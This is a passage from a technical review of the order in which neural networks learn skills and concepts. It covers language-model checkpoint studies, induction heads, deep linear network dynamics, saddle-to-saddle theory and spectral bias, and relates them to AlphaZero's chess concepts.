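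The first two rows give some evidence against this second explanation. A threshold of 50% should leave fewer failures than one of 80%, yet it produced more agreement. But a model can pass the true-or-false tasks at 50% by guessing, which could create a shared group at the start of the order instead. Computing the correlation only over tasks that both models learned, and that neither could pass by guessing, would show how much of the agreement is about order. Until then, the broad sequence from copying to multi-step reasoning is better supported than any figure for how closely the models follow it.

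### Composites and their components

The evidence for the other half of the hypothesis was weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. In the other 22, it emerged before at least one component, and in three of those it emerged before both.

If a composite and its two components emerged in random order, the composite would come last, between its components, or first in about 25 cases each. In the observed cases, it came last in 54, between them in 19 and first in 3, so composites tend to emerge after their components.

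The tasks that write a word backwards inflate the first count. A composite that a model never learns is automatically counted as coming after its components, and these tasks make up nearly a third of all composites. If they also supplied the same share of the cases, about 24 of the 54 would be automatic, and the rest would split 30 to 22. That would still be better than chance, but exceptions would be common.

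A composite task may also come later than its components without depending on them. The model has to get both parts right, so an error in either one makes the answer wrong. If it is 85% accurate at forming "-ing" words and 90% accurate at capitals, and the errors are independent, it gets the combined task right 76.5% of the time. It passes the 80% threshold on both components but not on the composite, even though it has nothing more to learn about combining them.

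Some of the exceptions probably come from the design of the tasks. All three cases in which a composite came before both components involve taking a first letter. The simple version of this task uses a whole sentence, while the composites use a single word, which may be easier. In another composite, the model is supposed to reverse a word and then give the first letter, but it can skip the reversal and give the last letter of the original word. These exceptions are weak evidence against the idea that networks build complex skills from simple ones, because the supposed components were not always necessary.

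### Predicting a learning curve from activations

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a model's activations show which tasks it learns on a similar schedule. For each task, they averaged the model's activations at the last token before the answer, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. This average, called a function vector, is meant to capture the computation that the task requires. The original method, from Todd and colleagues, averages the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Liu and colleagues used selected heads for one model and a whole layer's activations for the others.

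They then hid the learning curve of one composite task $c$ and predicted it from the curves of the other tasks. The prediction is a weighted sum,

$$\hat{a}_c(t) = \sum_j w_j\, a_j(t)$$

where $a_j(t)$ is the accuracy on task $j$ at checkpoint $t$. The weights $w_j$ depend only on the function vectors, and tasks with vectors close to that of $c$ generally count for more. After dropping tasks with almost flat curves, mostly the ones that reverse words, they had 26 composites to predict.

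The average $R^2$ was between about 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. For OLMo-2 7B, $R^2$ was 0.99 for translating French into English capitals but 0.51 for translating English into French capitals.

These scores are easier to achieve than they look. Here $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so a prediction with the right shape but half the right height would still score 1. Most learning curves also rise, and any two rising curves correlate. For example, if one skill jumps from 0 to 1 after the fifth of 20 checkpoints and another does so after the seventh, using either curve to predict the other gives an $R^2$ of 0.62. Comparing these scores with those from using the average curve of all the other tasks as the prediction would show how much the function vectors add.

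A low average error in accuracy is harder to achieve by chance. The error was between 0.07 and 0.20 when the prediction could use both simple and composite tasks. It rose by 0.135 on average with simple tasks alone, so much of the predictive accuracy came from other composite tasks. Some of these closely resemble the hidden task, such as the same translation in lower case. The method also needs prompts that the model already answers correctly, so it can't forecast when a model will learn a skill it still lacks entirely.

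### From single words to longer sequences

Liu and colleagues used checkpoints at least 20 billion tokens apart, so they could not determine the order of events within the first few billion tokens. Other studies that looked at this period more closely have found that a model's early predictions depend mostly on how common each word is.

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words. An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word from how often it followed the previous $n-1$ words in the training text:

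$$P_n(w_i) = \frac{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_i)}{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1})}$$

With $n = 1$, the probability is the word's overall frequency, so a 1-gram model predicts "the" after any text, including "she drank a cup of". A 2-gram model uses only "of" and probably still predicts "the". A 3-gram model uses "cup of" and can predict "tea".

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared n-gram probabilities with the predictions of 1,418 model checkpoints. The models had 14 million to 12 billion weights and included transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. In all of them, the match with 1-grams peaked first, then the match with 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the predictions came to match longer n-grams more closely, they matched shorter ones less closely,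 especially in large models.

These heuristics overlap, since common words also appear in common sequences. Michaelov and colleagues therefore fitted a single regression that predicts a model's log-probability for each word from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. At first, the weight on frequency rose sharply while the weight on 5-grams stayed at or slightly below zero. The weight on frequency then fell as the weight on 5-grams rose, after which both changed more slowly. The weight on similarity in meaning rose early and stayed up.

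At the height of the frequency phase, the three heuristics explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the predictions. They explained less afterwards, but still at least half, even in the largest models. The large models were improving on standard benchmarks by then, so they had presumably begun to use cues that n-grams miss.

This is some of the strongest evidence for a common order in any kind of network, because it uses the same measure for every $n$ and the result holds across architectures and datasets. Michaelov and colleagues also list earlier studies with similar results, including *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2022), by Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues. However, the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens. The timing also varied, with larger Pythia models entering the phases earlier than smaller ones and the larger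 GPT-2 model entering them later than the smaller one.

The order concerns statistical patterns, which are very different from skills such as translation. It may be hard to avoid, because common words appear in every batch, while a particular five-word sequence may appear only a few times in the whole of training.

### Induction heads

N-gram statistics from the training text don't help a model predict a name that never appeared in that text. If an article introduces a Dr Velmar Oskin and later mentions "Dr Velmar", a reader expects "Oskin" to follow. A transformer can make the same prediction using an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made the formation of induction heads the best-known example of a distinct event in language-model training.

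The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Oskin" carries the information that "Velmar" came before. When "Velmar" appears again, the second head, the induction head, uses this information to attend to the position of "Oskin" and raises the probability of "Oskin" as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones.

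Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 500th and 50th tokens of a text, since a model that uses the context well should predict later tokens better. In every model with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared in a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. The loss curve shows a bump during this period.

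The researchers then tested whether the heads caused the improvement. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement in in-context learning shifted with them. Disabling the heads in small trained models removed much of the models' ability to learn in context. Olsson and colleagues call the evidence causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones, where other mechanisms may have formed at the same time.

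*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same timing in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. The loss fell suddenly as induction heads formed in the second layer, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Cutting the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output then lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The same cut lowered accuracy more at earlier checkpoints, so the network had first used a cruder method and later replaced it.

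When induction heads emerge depends on how researchers set up the training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length would make it take about four times as long. If this holds for full language models, a longer context could delay induction heads until after the model learns some skill that doesn't depend on context length, which would change the order of learning.

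### Features inside Pythia

An induction head can't work until an earlier head supplies information about the previous token, and the features in a model's activations appear in a matching order. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to follow features across 32 checkpoints of each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for induction, and others that respond to the wider context, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

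Most features in both models began to form around step 1,000. Even random weights respond differently to different tokens, so some features existed before training, but these gradually faded. Once formed, a feature usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. The direction representing a feature changed so much around step 1,000 that the directions before and after were nearly unrelated.

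Complex features tended to peak later, but only slightly. Ge and colleagues had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex), based on the passages that activated each one most strongly. The correlation between complexity and the time of the peak was 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in peak time. Complexity would therefore be a poor guide to when any particular feature forms.

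A feature's meaning can also change after the model's test scores have stopped improving, when a behavioural test would not detect the change. *Crosscoding Through Time* reports that detectors for grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, replaced detectors for particular tokens, such as the word ending "-ists".

Induction appears at very different times in these studies. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form after about 2.5 billion tokens, which corresponds to around step 1,200 in Pythia's training, while most of the induction features that Ge and colleagues followed appeared after step 10,000, or about 21 billion tokens. Both results can be right, because the test for induction heads uses repeated random tokens and detects the general mechanism, whereas an induction feature responds to repetition of particular content. The mechanism could form early, and the model could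 keep learning new uses for it through most of training.

### Fifty training runs

Liu and colleagues studied only one training run of each model, so some of the differences in learning order between models could be due to chance. To measure the effect of chance, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models in *PolyPythias*. Together with the five original models, these gave ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs at the same size differed only in their starting weights and in how the training text was shuffled into batches.

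The main changes came at similar times in nearly all the runs. Answers to test questions began to improve around step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues also fitted probes for seven properties of text, including parts of speech, pronoun reference, sentiment and topic. These probes began to improve at about the same step, and most levelled off by about step 10,000. Many properties became readable together, as the chess concepts did in AlphaZero, so the probes are better evidence that learning of these properties started in a common period than that it followed a detailed order.

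| Pythia training step | Tokens | What changed | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 2 billion | Most features began to form | Crosscoders |
| About 1,000 | 2 billion | Test answers began to improve | Accuracy |
| 1,000–5,000 | 2–10 billion | Previous-token features appeared | Crosscoders |
| 1,000–10,000 | 2–21 billion | Seven properties of text became readable | Probes |
| 10,000–100,000 | 21–210 billion | Most induction and context features appeared | Crosscoders |

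However, models of the same size often gave different answers to the same question. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa settled at around 0.5, which means that two models chose the same answer about 63% of the time on questions with four equally popular options. It had been about 0.7 around step 1,000, but the researchers suspect that the models were then all choosing the same wrong answer by default.

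Two of the fifty runs, both among the ten runs of the largest model, had sudden jumps in the loss and drops in accuracy. The smaller models lost some of their accuracy between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so passing a threshold early did not guarantee that a model kept the skill. The largest model has 410 million weights, the smallest size that Liu and colleagues tested, so the runs don't show how much chance affects the order in larger models.

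### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss

A language model's loss usually falls smoothly, apart from the bump when induction heads form, but averaging can hide jumps in what the model learns, as it can in AlphaZero's results. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding these jumps.

They split the change in loss in two ways. They followed each example $x$ separately, and they divided each movement of the weights $\theta$ into components along fixed directions $b$. Apart from a correction for curvature, the change in loss between two checkpoints is

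$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \big(b \cdot \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b \cdot (\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)$$

Each term gives the part of the change that comes from movement along one direction. Adding these parts up over training gives every example one curve for each direction. An algorithm then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes, without being given a list of concepts, and the researchers look for what the examples in each group have in common.

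They first tried this on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position, since the network learned them at different times, but did not separate digits that need a carried 1 from those that don't. In the best group, 51% of the examples involved a carry, about what random selection would give, compared with 97% using POLCA. More than a third of the POLCA groups also had their sharpest change after the overall loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

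In a second model, trained on Wikipedia, the groups corresponded to points of grammar. One group contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. The researchers chose the final labels by hand after looking at typical examples, so this evidence is weaker than the result for carrying, where they knew the right answer in advance.

The jumps occur in one direction's contribution to the loss, while the total loss on the same examples can remain smooth. A network may therefore have a hidden breakthrough in carrying without suddenly improving at sums that require carrying. The two models had only 9 million and 40 million weights, and the method needs frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment).

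## Why stronger signals are learned first: the dynamics of gradient descent

The studies described so far record when networks learn things, but they don't explain why gradient descent produces a particular order. The clearest mathematical explanation comes from the deep linear network, which is simple enough to solve on paper. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how such a network learns and found that it picks up the strongest correlations between its inputs and outputs first.

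A deep linear network has several layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them. Multiplying by each layer's weight matrix in turn gives the same result as multiplying by a single combined matrix, so the extra layers don't let the network compute anything new, but they do change how it learns. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that this makes deep linear networks a manageable way to study how depth affects learning, separately from how it affects what a network can compute.

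### Modes and their strengths

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, use the example of a network that learns facts about living things. It has one input number for each of four items. The number for the current item is 1 and the others are 0. The outputs are the item's properties. This is a slightly extended version of their data:

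| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with the pattern across the outputs that goes with it. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits the matrix $\Sigma$ of correlations between outputs and inputs (here, simply the table) into modes:

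$$\Sigma = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

The vector $v_k$ gives each item's place in the pattern, $u_k$ gives each property's place, and $s_k$ is the strength of the mode. A mode is stronger when more items and properties follow its pattern and when they follow it more consistently.

In this table, the strongest mode has a strength of 2.65 and covers what the four items have in common. The next, at 1.73, separates animals from plants. Two more modes, each with a strength of 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

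The derivation assumes whitened inputs, meaning that every input has the same average square and the average product of any two is zero. The four inputs here meet this condition exactly.

### How fast a mode grows

For one mode in a network with two layers of weights, let $p$ be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer and $q$ the weight from there to the output pattern. The network's own version of the mode has size $a = pq$, and the loss is lowest when $a$ equals $s$. For the loss $\frac{1}{2}(s - pq)^2$, gradient descent with very small steps gives

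$$\tau \frac{dp}{dt} = q\,(s - pq), \qquad \tau \frac{dq}{dt} = p\,(s - pq)$$

Here $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate doubles all the times given below. How fast each layer's weight grows depends on the other layer's weight. If $q$ is close to zero, changing $p$ hardly affects the output, so gradient descent hardly changes $p$.

Suppose that the weights start small and balanced, with $p = q$. These equations never change $p^2 - q^2$, so the weights stay balanced. Then $a = p^2$, and the two equations reduce to one:

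$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

While $a$ is tiny, $s - a$ is almost equal to $s$, and $a$ grows exponentially at a rate of $2s/\tau$. A mode with four times the strength therefore has four times the growth rate. Growth slows as $a$ approaches $s$, which makes the whole curve S-shaped. From a starting size $a_0$, the mode reaches half its final size at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s - a_0}{a_0}$$

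If two modes start at 0.001 with strengths of 1 and 0.25, the stronger one reaches half its final size at about 3.5τ and the weaker one at about 11τ. When the stronger mode is 99% complete, at 5.8τ, the weaker one has reached only 7% of its final size. In chess, the stronger mode might be "material" and the weaker one "mobility", but these labels are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the strengths in AlphaZero.

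With a single layer of weights, the equation for a mode's size $b$ is instead

$$\tau \frac{db}{dt} = s - b$$

The strong mode now starts growing four times as fast, but it also has to grow four times as much, so both modes reach half their final size at 0.69τ. In this setting, the tendency to learn stronger modes first comes from the network's depth.

The definition of onset still matters, as it does for real networks:

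| Network | Definition of onset | Strong mode ($s = 1$) | Weak mode ($s = 0.25$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Half of final size | 0.69τ | 0.69τ |
| One layer | Size of 0.2 | 0.22τ | 1.6τ |
| Two layers | Half of final size | 3.5τ | 11τ |
| Two layers | Size of 0.2 | 2.8τ | 14τ |

With a fixed threshold, the strong mode seems to be learned first even in the one-layer network, but only because it ends up larger. In the two-layer network, it is learned first by either definition.

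More layers widen the gap. For $D$ layers of weights that start equal, Saxe and colleagues derive

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = D\, a^{\,2 - 2/D}\,(s - a)$$

which gives the two earlier equations when $D$ is 1 or 2. With three layers and the same starting size of 0.001, the strong mode reaches half its final size at about 9τ and the weak one at about 35τ.

These solutions require starting weights chosen so that the modes don't interfere with one another. The researchers tested whether this mattered by simulating a linear network with small random starting weights and a nonlinear network that uses tanh. The task had 32 inputs, each with 1,000 properties. The formula approximated both networks' learning curves reasonably well, though the researchers warn that the match with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

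The assumption of whitened inputs matters. Without it, a one-layer network can also learn in order, because it learns slowly along input directions that vary little. A direction with a quarter of the variance takes four times as long to learn, 2.8τ instead of 0.69τ, however closely it is related to the output. Chess inputs are far from whitened, since pawns are much more common than queens. Input variance could therefore contribute, along with the strength of the correlations, to the order in which AlphaZero learns concepts.

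### Plateaus, drops and saddle points

In the two-layer example, the loss starts at $\frac{1}{2}(1^2 + 0.25^2) = 0.53$. It stays there for a while, drops to about 0.03 as the network learns the strong mode, and then falls much more slowly to zero as it learns the weak one.

The slow periods occur near saddle points, which are points where the gradient is zero but the loss would fall if the weights moved in the right direction. One saddle point is where all the weights are zero, because neither layer can grow while the other is at zero. A network with small starting weights begins close to this point and leaves mainly along the strongest mode. It then approaches a second saddle point, where it has fitted the strong mode and the weak one is still near zero. Saxe and colleagues note that a two-layer linear network has no poor solutions in which it could get permanently stuck, since every point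 where the gradient vanishes is either a saddle point or a best possible solution.

Smaller starting weights make the stages more distinct. If both modes start at one millionth instead of one thousandth, the half-way times move to 6.9τ and 25τ. The rises take no longer than before, so the waits before them make up a larger share of training.

The second drop removes only 6% of the original loss. In a network with thousands of modes, drops like this would overlap and be hard to see in the total loss. A network can therefore learn in stages even if its loss curve is smooth, as the hidden breakthroughs in language models also suggest.

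### Broad categories before fine ones

With a starting size of 0.001, the network in the living-things example takes 1.5τ to half-learn what all four items have in common and 2.2τ to half-learn the difference between animals and plants. It takes 3.5τ to half-learn the differences between the canary and salmon, and between the oak and rose.

Saxe and colleagues derive this broad-to-fine order for a general kind of hierarchical data. They generate each property by passing it down a family tree and occasionally changing it along a branch, so items with a recent common ancestor resemble each other. Distinctions near the top of the tree divide more items and show up in more properties, which makes their modes stronger. In an earlier simulation, a nonlinear network learned in the same order. It first distinguished animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual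 items.

A network that learns this way makes temporary mistakes. When it can tell animals from plants but not yet canaries from salmon, it treats a salmon as an average animal, and because half the animals in the table fly, it partly predicts that a salmon flies. In the example above, the output for "a salmon flies" rises from about 0 to 0.38 at 2.6τ, then returns to 0, even though the network never received an example of a flying fish. A one-layer network starting from zero doesn't make this mistake, because at any given time it has learned the same fraction of every mode.

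This complicates behavioural tests, because the network would correctly deny at the start of training that salmon can fly, then become less sure, and later deny it again. AlphaZero also adopted some opening moves and later dropped them. Temporary errors of this kind could be part of the reason, but its opponents were also changing.

Networks trained by gradient descent do not always learn broad categories first. In the same paper, Saxe and colleagues construct data in which categories in the middle of the hierarchy, such as birds and fish, differ very sharply from one another. The modes for those categories are then the strongest, so the network learns them first. In another dataset, the most specific categories have the strongest modes, and the network learns those first.

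A category can also be too weak for a network to learn at all. Suppose a category has $K_o$ items and $K_f$ properties in a noisy dataset of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties. A typical property of the category is present with probability $p$ inside it, and any other property is present with probability $q$. Saxe and colleagues find that learning depends on

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

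and that the network misses the category completely if $C$ is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 properties has a $C$ of 1.26, so the network can learn it. One with 30 of each has a $C$ of 0.71, so the network can't. Some concepts may therefore have no onset however long training lasts.

### Stages in other kinds of network

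Linear networks are too limited for most practical tasks. In the preprint *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) look for the same stages in networks with nonlinear, convolutional and attention layers. They treat a layer as a set of interchangeable units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads.

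They prove that if the gradient is zero for some solution in a small network, a larger network of the same design can copy that solution and its gradient will also be zero. The best solution for a one-unit network can therefore become a saddle point for a two-unit network. They also prove that a network whose weights make it equivalent to a smaller one stays equivalent to it under idealised gradient descent. For example, two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates, so they continue to act as one neuron.

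Together, these results provide a route from one saddle point to the next, with the network effectively using one or a few more units each time, but they don't prove that training follows it. To argue that it does, Zhang and colleagues analyse how small weights grow in particular two-layer networks, and they describe part of the argument as heuristic. In their simulations, the stages appear in linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks.

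They find that the stages in linear networks come from differences in strength between modes. In simplified attention layers, the stages come from differences in starting weights between heads, because a head grows faster the larger it already is. As a simple example, suppose each head's weight follows $dv/dt = v^2$. If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the second is still at about 0.038 when the first reaches 1, so a 25% lead has grown to a factor of 26. Adding heads reduces the gaps between their starting weights and shortens the plateaus, whereas widening a linear network has little effect.

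*Alternating Gradient Flows* suggests, however, that on at least one task the stages in attention layers have a non-random order. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) divide the neurons of a two-layer network into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones. During a plateau, each dormant neuron slowly turns towards whatever would best reduce the remaining error. The first to grow large enough becomes active, the loss drops, and the active neurons settle into a new balance. The remaining dormant neurons then repeat this process with the error that is left.

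When Kunin and colleagues apply this to a simplified attention layer, the dormant heads all turn towards the strongest pattern in the inputs that no active head has captured. Chance affects which head learns it first and when, but the data determine which pattern that is.

They also study a nonlinear network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder, as on a clock. In one experiment, they encoded each number as a mixture of three waves with magnitudes of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the waves in that order. In their theory, the minimum wait for each new wave is inversely proportional to the cube of its magnitude. Halving a wave's magnitude therefore makes the minimum wait eight times as long, a much larger increase than in the linear network.

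The paper proves that its two-step description matches gradient descent only for one very simple type of linear network, as the starting weights shrink to zero. The description is also limited to two-layer networks, and the paper notes that real loss curves don't always show visible steps.

Less is known about deeper nonlinear networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, show that when such a network leaves its first saddle point in the most favourable direction, one direction dominates the weights of its deeper layers. In layer $\ell$, this dominant direction is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as strong as any other, so it is at least twice as strong in layer 16. They suggest, but do not prove, that the network then moves through further saddle points.

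### What removes the stages

Large starting weights can remove the order. If the modes with strengths of 1 and 0.25 both start at 0.1 instead of 0.001, the strong one reaches half its final size at 1.1τ and the weak one at 0.8τ, because the weak one started at 40% of its final size. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, larger random starting weights gradually shortened the plateaus, though networks with intermediate starting weights still learned simpler solutions first.

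The arrangement of the weights matters too. Zhang and colleagues also started a linear network with large weights arranged so that it behaved almost like a smaller network. Its loss fell immediately but then went through plateaus as before.

In deep networks, the length of the first plateau depends on how many layers start with small weights. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove this for smooth nonlinear rules such as tanh. If the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the others at ordinary size, the plateau lasts for a time proportional to

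$$\log(1/\varepsilon) \ \text{ for } r = 2, \qquad \varepsilon^{-(r-2)} \ \text{ for } r \ge 3$$

The length of the plateau doesn't depend on the weight scale $\varepsilon$ when only one layer has small initial weights, but with four such layers, making those weights ten times smaller makes the plateau a hundred times longer.

Very wide networks can also avoid plateaus by training in the "lazy regime". Small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the output, so each weight needs to change only slightly. The output then depends almost linearly on the weight changes, and training resembles that of a one-layer network with fixed features. Each part of the error shrinks exponentially from the start.

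Lazy networks can still learn in an order, because the parts of the error shrink at different rates. The networks' starting weights and inputs determine these rates. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes that in commonly used architectures, the rates strongly favour simple functions. AlphaZero probably didn't train in this regime, because lazy networks' internal activations hardly change during training, while many chess concepts became much easier to read from AlphaZero's activations.

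When the modes are equally strong, a linear network learns them together instead of in stages, and only the first plateau remains. In simplified attention layers, equal strengths shorten the plateaus but don't remove them, because the heads still start with different weights.

Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also remove the strongest-first order. Muon is an optimiser that gives all the directions in a layer's update roughly the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that plain gradient descent grows the weights of a deep linear network along one direction at a time, and that a simplified version of Muon does not. If $p$ and $q$ grew at the same constant speed for every mode, the mode with a strength of 0.25 would reach half its final size in half the time taken by the mode with a strength of 1, because it has less far to grow.

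SAM, an optimiser that looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss, has a milder effect. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), it learns different directions in the data more evenly than gradient descent. An order that one optimiser produces may therefore disappear under another, even with the same network and data.

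### What the account predicts for chess

The account predicts that AlphaZero's network will learn material first if material correlates most strongly with the results of its early games. Researchers could check this by measuring how well each concept predicts those results. Under the two-layer equation, a concept that takes twice as long as material to emerge should have a little under half its strength. Without such measurements, researchers can use the account to explain almost any order after the fact by assuming that whatever came first was strongest. They can explain Hex in the same way, by assuming that the nine patterns had similar strengths.

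The prediction about agreement between training runs is more useful because it doesn't require knowing exact strengths. The mode with a strength of 0.25 would have to start about 38 times larger to catch up with the one with a strength of 1. A mode with a strength of 0.9 would need to start only 1.8 times larger, which could easily happen by chance. The order of learning should therefore be consistent across runs for concepts of very different strength, but vary for those of nearly equal strength. The limited evidence from AlphaZero fits this, since its runs learned concepts in broadly the same order but differed in some details.

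How AlphaZero learned about material also resembles the broad-to-fine pattern. It began to favour having more material well before its values for individual pieces settled. A general preference for more pieces affects almost every unequal position, while the exact value of a knight affects fewer. This is an interpretation, because nobody has separated the two into modes.

This account fits AlphaZero's value head less easily because the head has a single output. A fully connected linear network with one output and whitened inputs has only one mode. If material and mobility had correlations of 1 and 0.25 with the result, that mode would combine them in fixed proportions and have a strength of $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.25^2} = 1.03$. Both concepts would reach half their final weight at the same time, 3.4τ. Rawal and DeWeese prove a related result for deep nonlinear networks with one output, in which the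 features leave the first saddle point together instead of one by one.

Under a fixed threshold, this joint growth would still look like an order, but it can't explain why material's weight later declined.

AlphaZero might learn the concepts separately anyway, for two reasons. First, its value head shares most of the network with the policy head, which has an output for every possible move, so the shared layers feed many outputs. Second, some designs produce stages even with a single output. Kunin and colleagues analyse a network in which each input has its own pair of weights, multiplied together. With whitened inputs and small, balanced starting weights, material and mobility would each follow the two-layer equation separately in this network, reaching their half-way points at 3.5τ and 11τ.

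The derivation also assumes fixed data, whereas AlphaZero's training games changed as it improved, so a concept's strength could rise or fall during training.

The largest omission is nonlinearity. An exposed king is dangerous while the queens are on the board, but in an endgame it can be an advantage because the king helps in the fight. If the two effects were equally large and equally common, king exposure would have no overall correlation with the result, so its strength would be zero and a linear network would never learn that it matters. Rawal and DeWeese also require some direct correlation between the inputs and the target. A nonlinear network can learn that exposure matters only when the queens are present, but we can't predict when in training it will learn this from the strength of a single correlation.

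## Simple functions before complex ones: simplicity bias and its evidence

Simplicity bias suggests that a network should learn late that an exposed king is dangerous only while the queens are on the board, because gradient descent adds complexity only as needed to reduce the remaining errors. The strength of a single correlation can't explain when the network learns this concept, because it depends on two features.

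The claim that networks learn simple functions before complex ones is a prediction only if researchers define "simple" before they see what the network learned first. Under four common definitions, a function is simple if it varies slowly, is close to linear, uses only basic statistics of the data, or seldom changes its output when part of the input changes. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that such definitions are not equivalent.

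### Slowly varying functions

Fourier analysis breaks a function into waves. Low-frequency waves rise and fall slowly as the input changes, and high-frequency waves do so quickly. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten waves from 200 evenly spaced points:

$$g(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} A_i \sin(2\pi k_i z + \varphi_i)$$

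The waves in the target had frequencies $k_i$ from 5 to 50. The network fitted the slower waves first when the amplitudes $A_i$ were equal, and also when they rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so it learned the strongest wave last. This is some of the clearest evidence that differences in amplitude don't fully explain spectral bias, the tendency to fit low frequencies first. The researchers measured progress by dividing each wave's amplitude in the network's output by its amplitude in the target. With an absolute threshold of 0.2, the slowest wave would have counted as unlearned even after a perfect fit, because its amplitude was only 0.1.

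Rahaman and colleagues suggest that networks learn low frequencies first because producing high ones requires a steep output. The size of a network's weights limits this steepness, and the weights grow only gradually during training. When the researchers randomly disturbed the weights of a trained network, its high frequencies also degraded more than its low ones, as if they depended on more precise weights.

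Researchers found a similar order with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after adding an artificial wave to the correct answers. A slow wave made the network worse on new digits, but a fast wave hardly affected its best performance because the network fitted the true answers before the wave.

For images, "frequency" can mean two things. A picture has high frequencies if its brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels. A classifier has high frequencies if a small change to the picture can change its answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, tested whether networks learn the low frequencies of the second kind first. A full Fourier transform over hundreds or thousands of pixels is not feasible, so they smoothed the labels instead. For each image $x_i$, they averaged the labels $y_j$ of all the images, giving more weight to similar ones:

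$$y_i^{\text{low}} = \frac{\sum_j y_j\, G(x_i - x_j)}{\sum_j G(x_i - x_j)}$$

$G$ is a bell curve that falls towards zero as two images become less alike. The smoothed label is the low-frequency part, and the rest of the label is the high-frequency part. The researchers split the networks' outputs in the same way and compared them with the labels during training on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In every network, including the much larger VGG16, the error in the low-frequency part fell much faster than the error in the high-frequency part.

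That result alone doesn't show whether networks learn low frequencies first because they are simpler or because they are stronger, since low frequencies dominate the labels in both datasets. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) stated the principle only for functions dominated by low frequencies. *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems* (2025) attributes the order to strength, arguing that networks learn global patterns first because these account for most of the early error. The experiment with rising amplitudes contradicts this as a general explanation, though it used a single input number and an artificial target.

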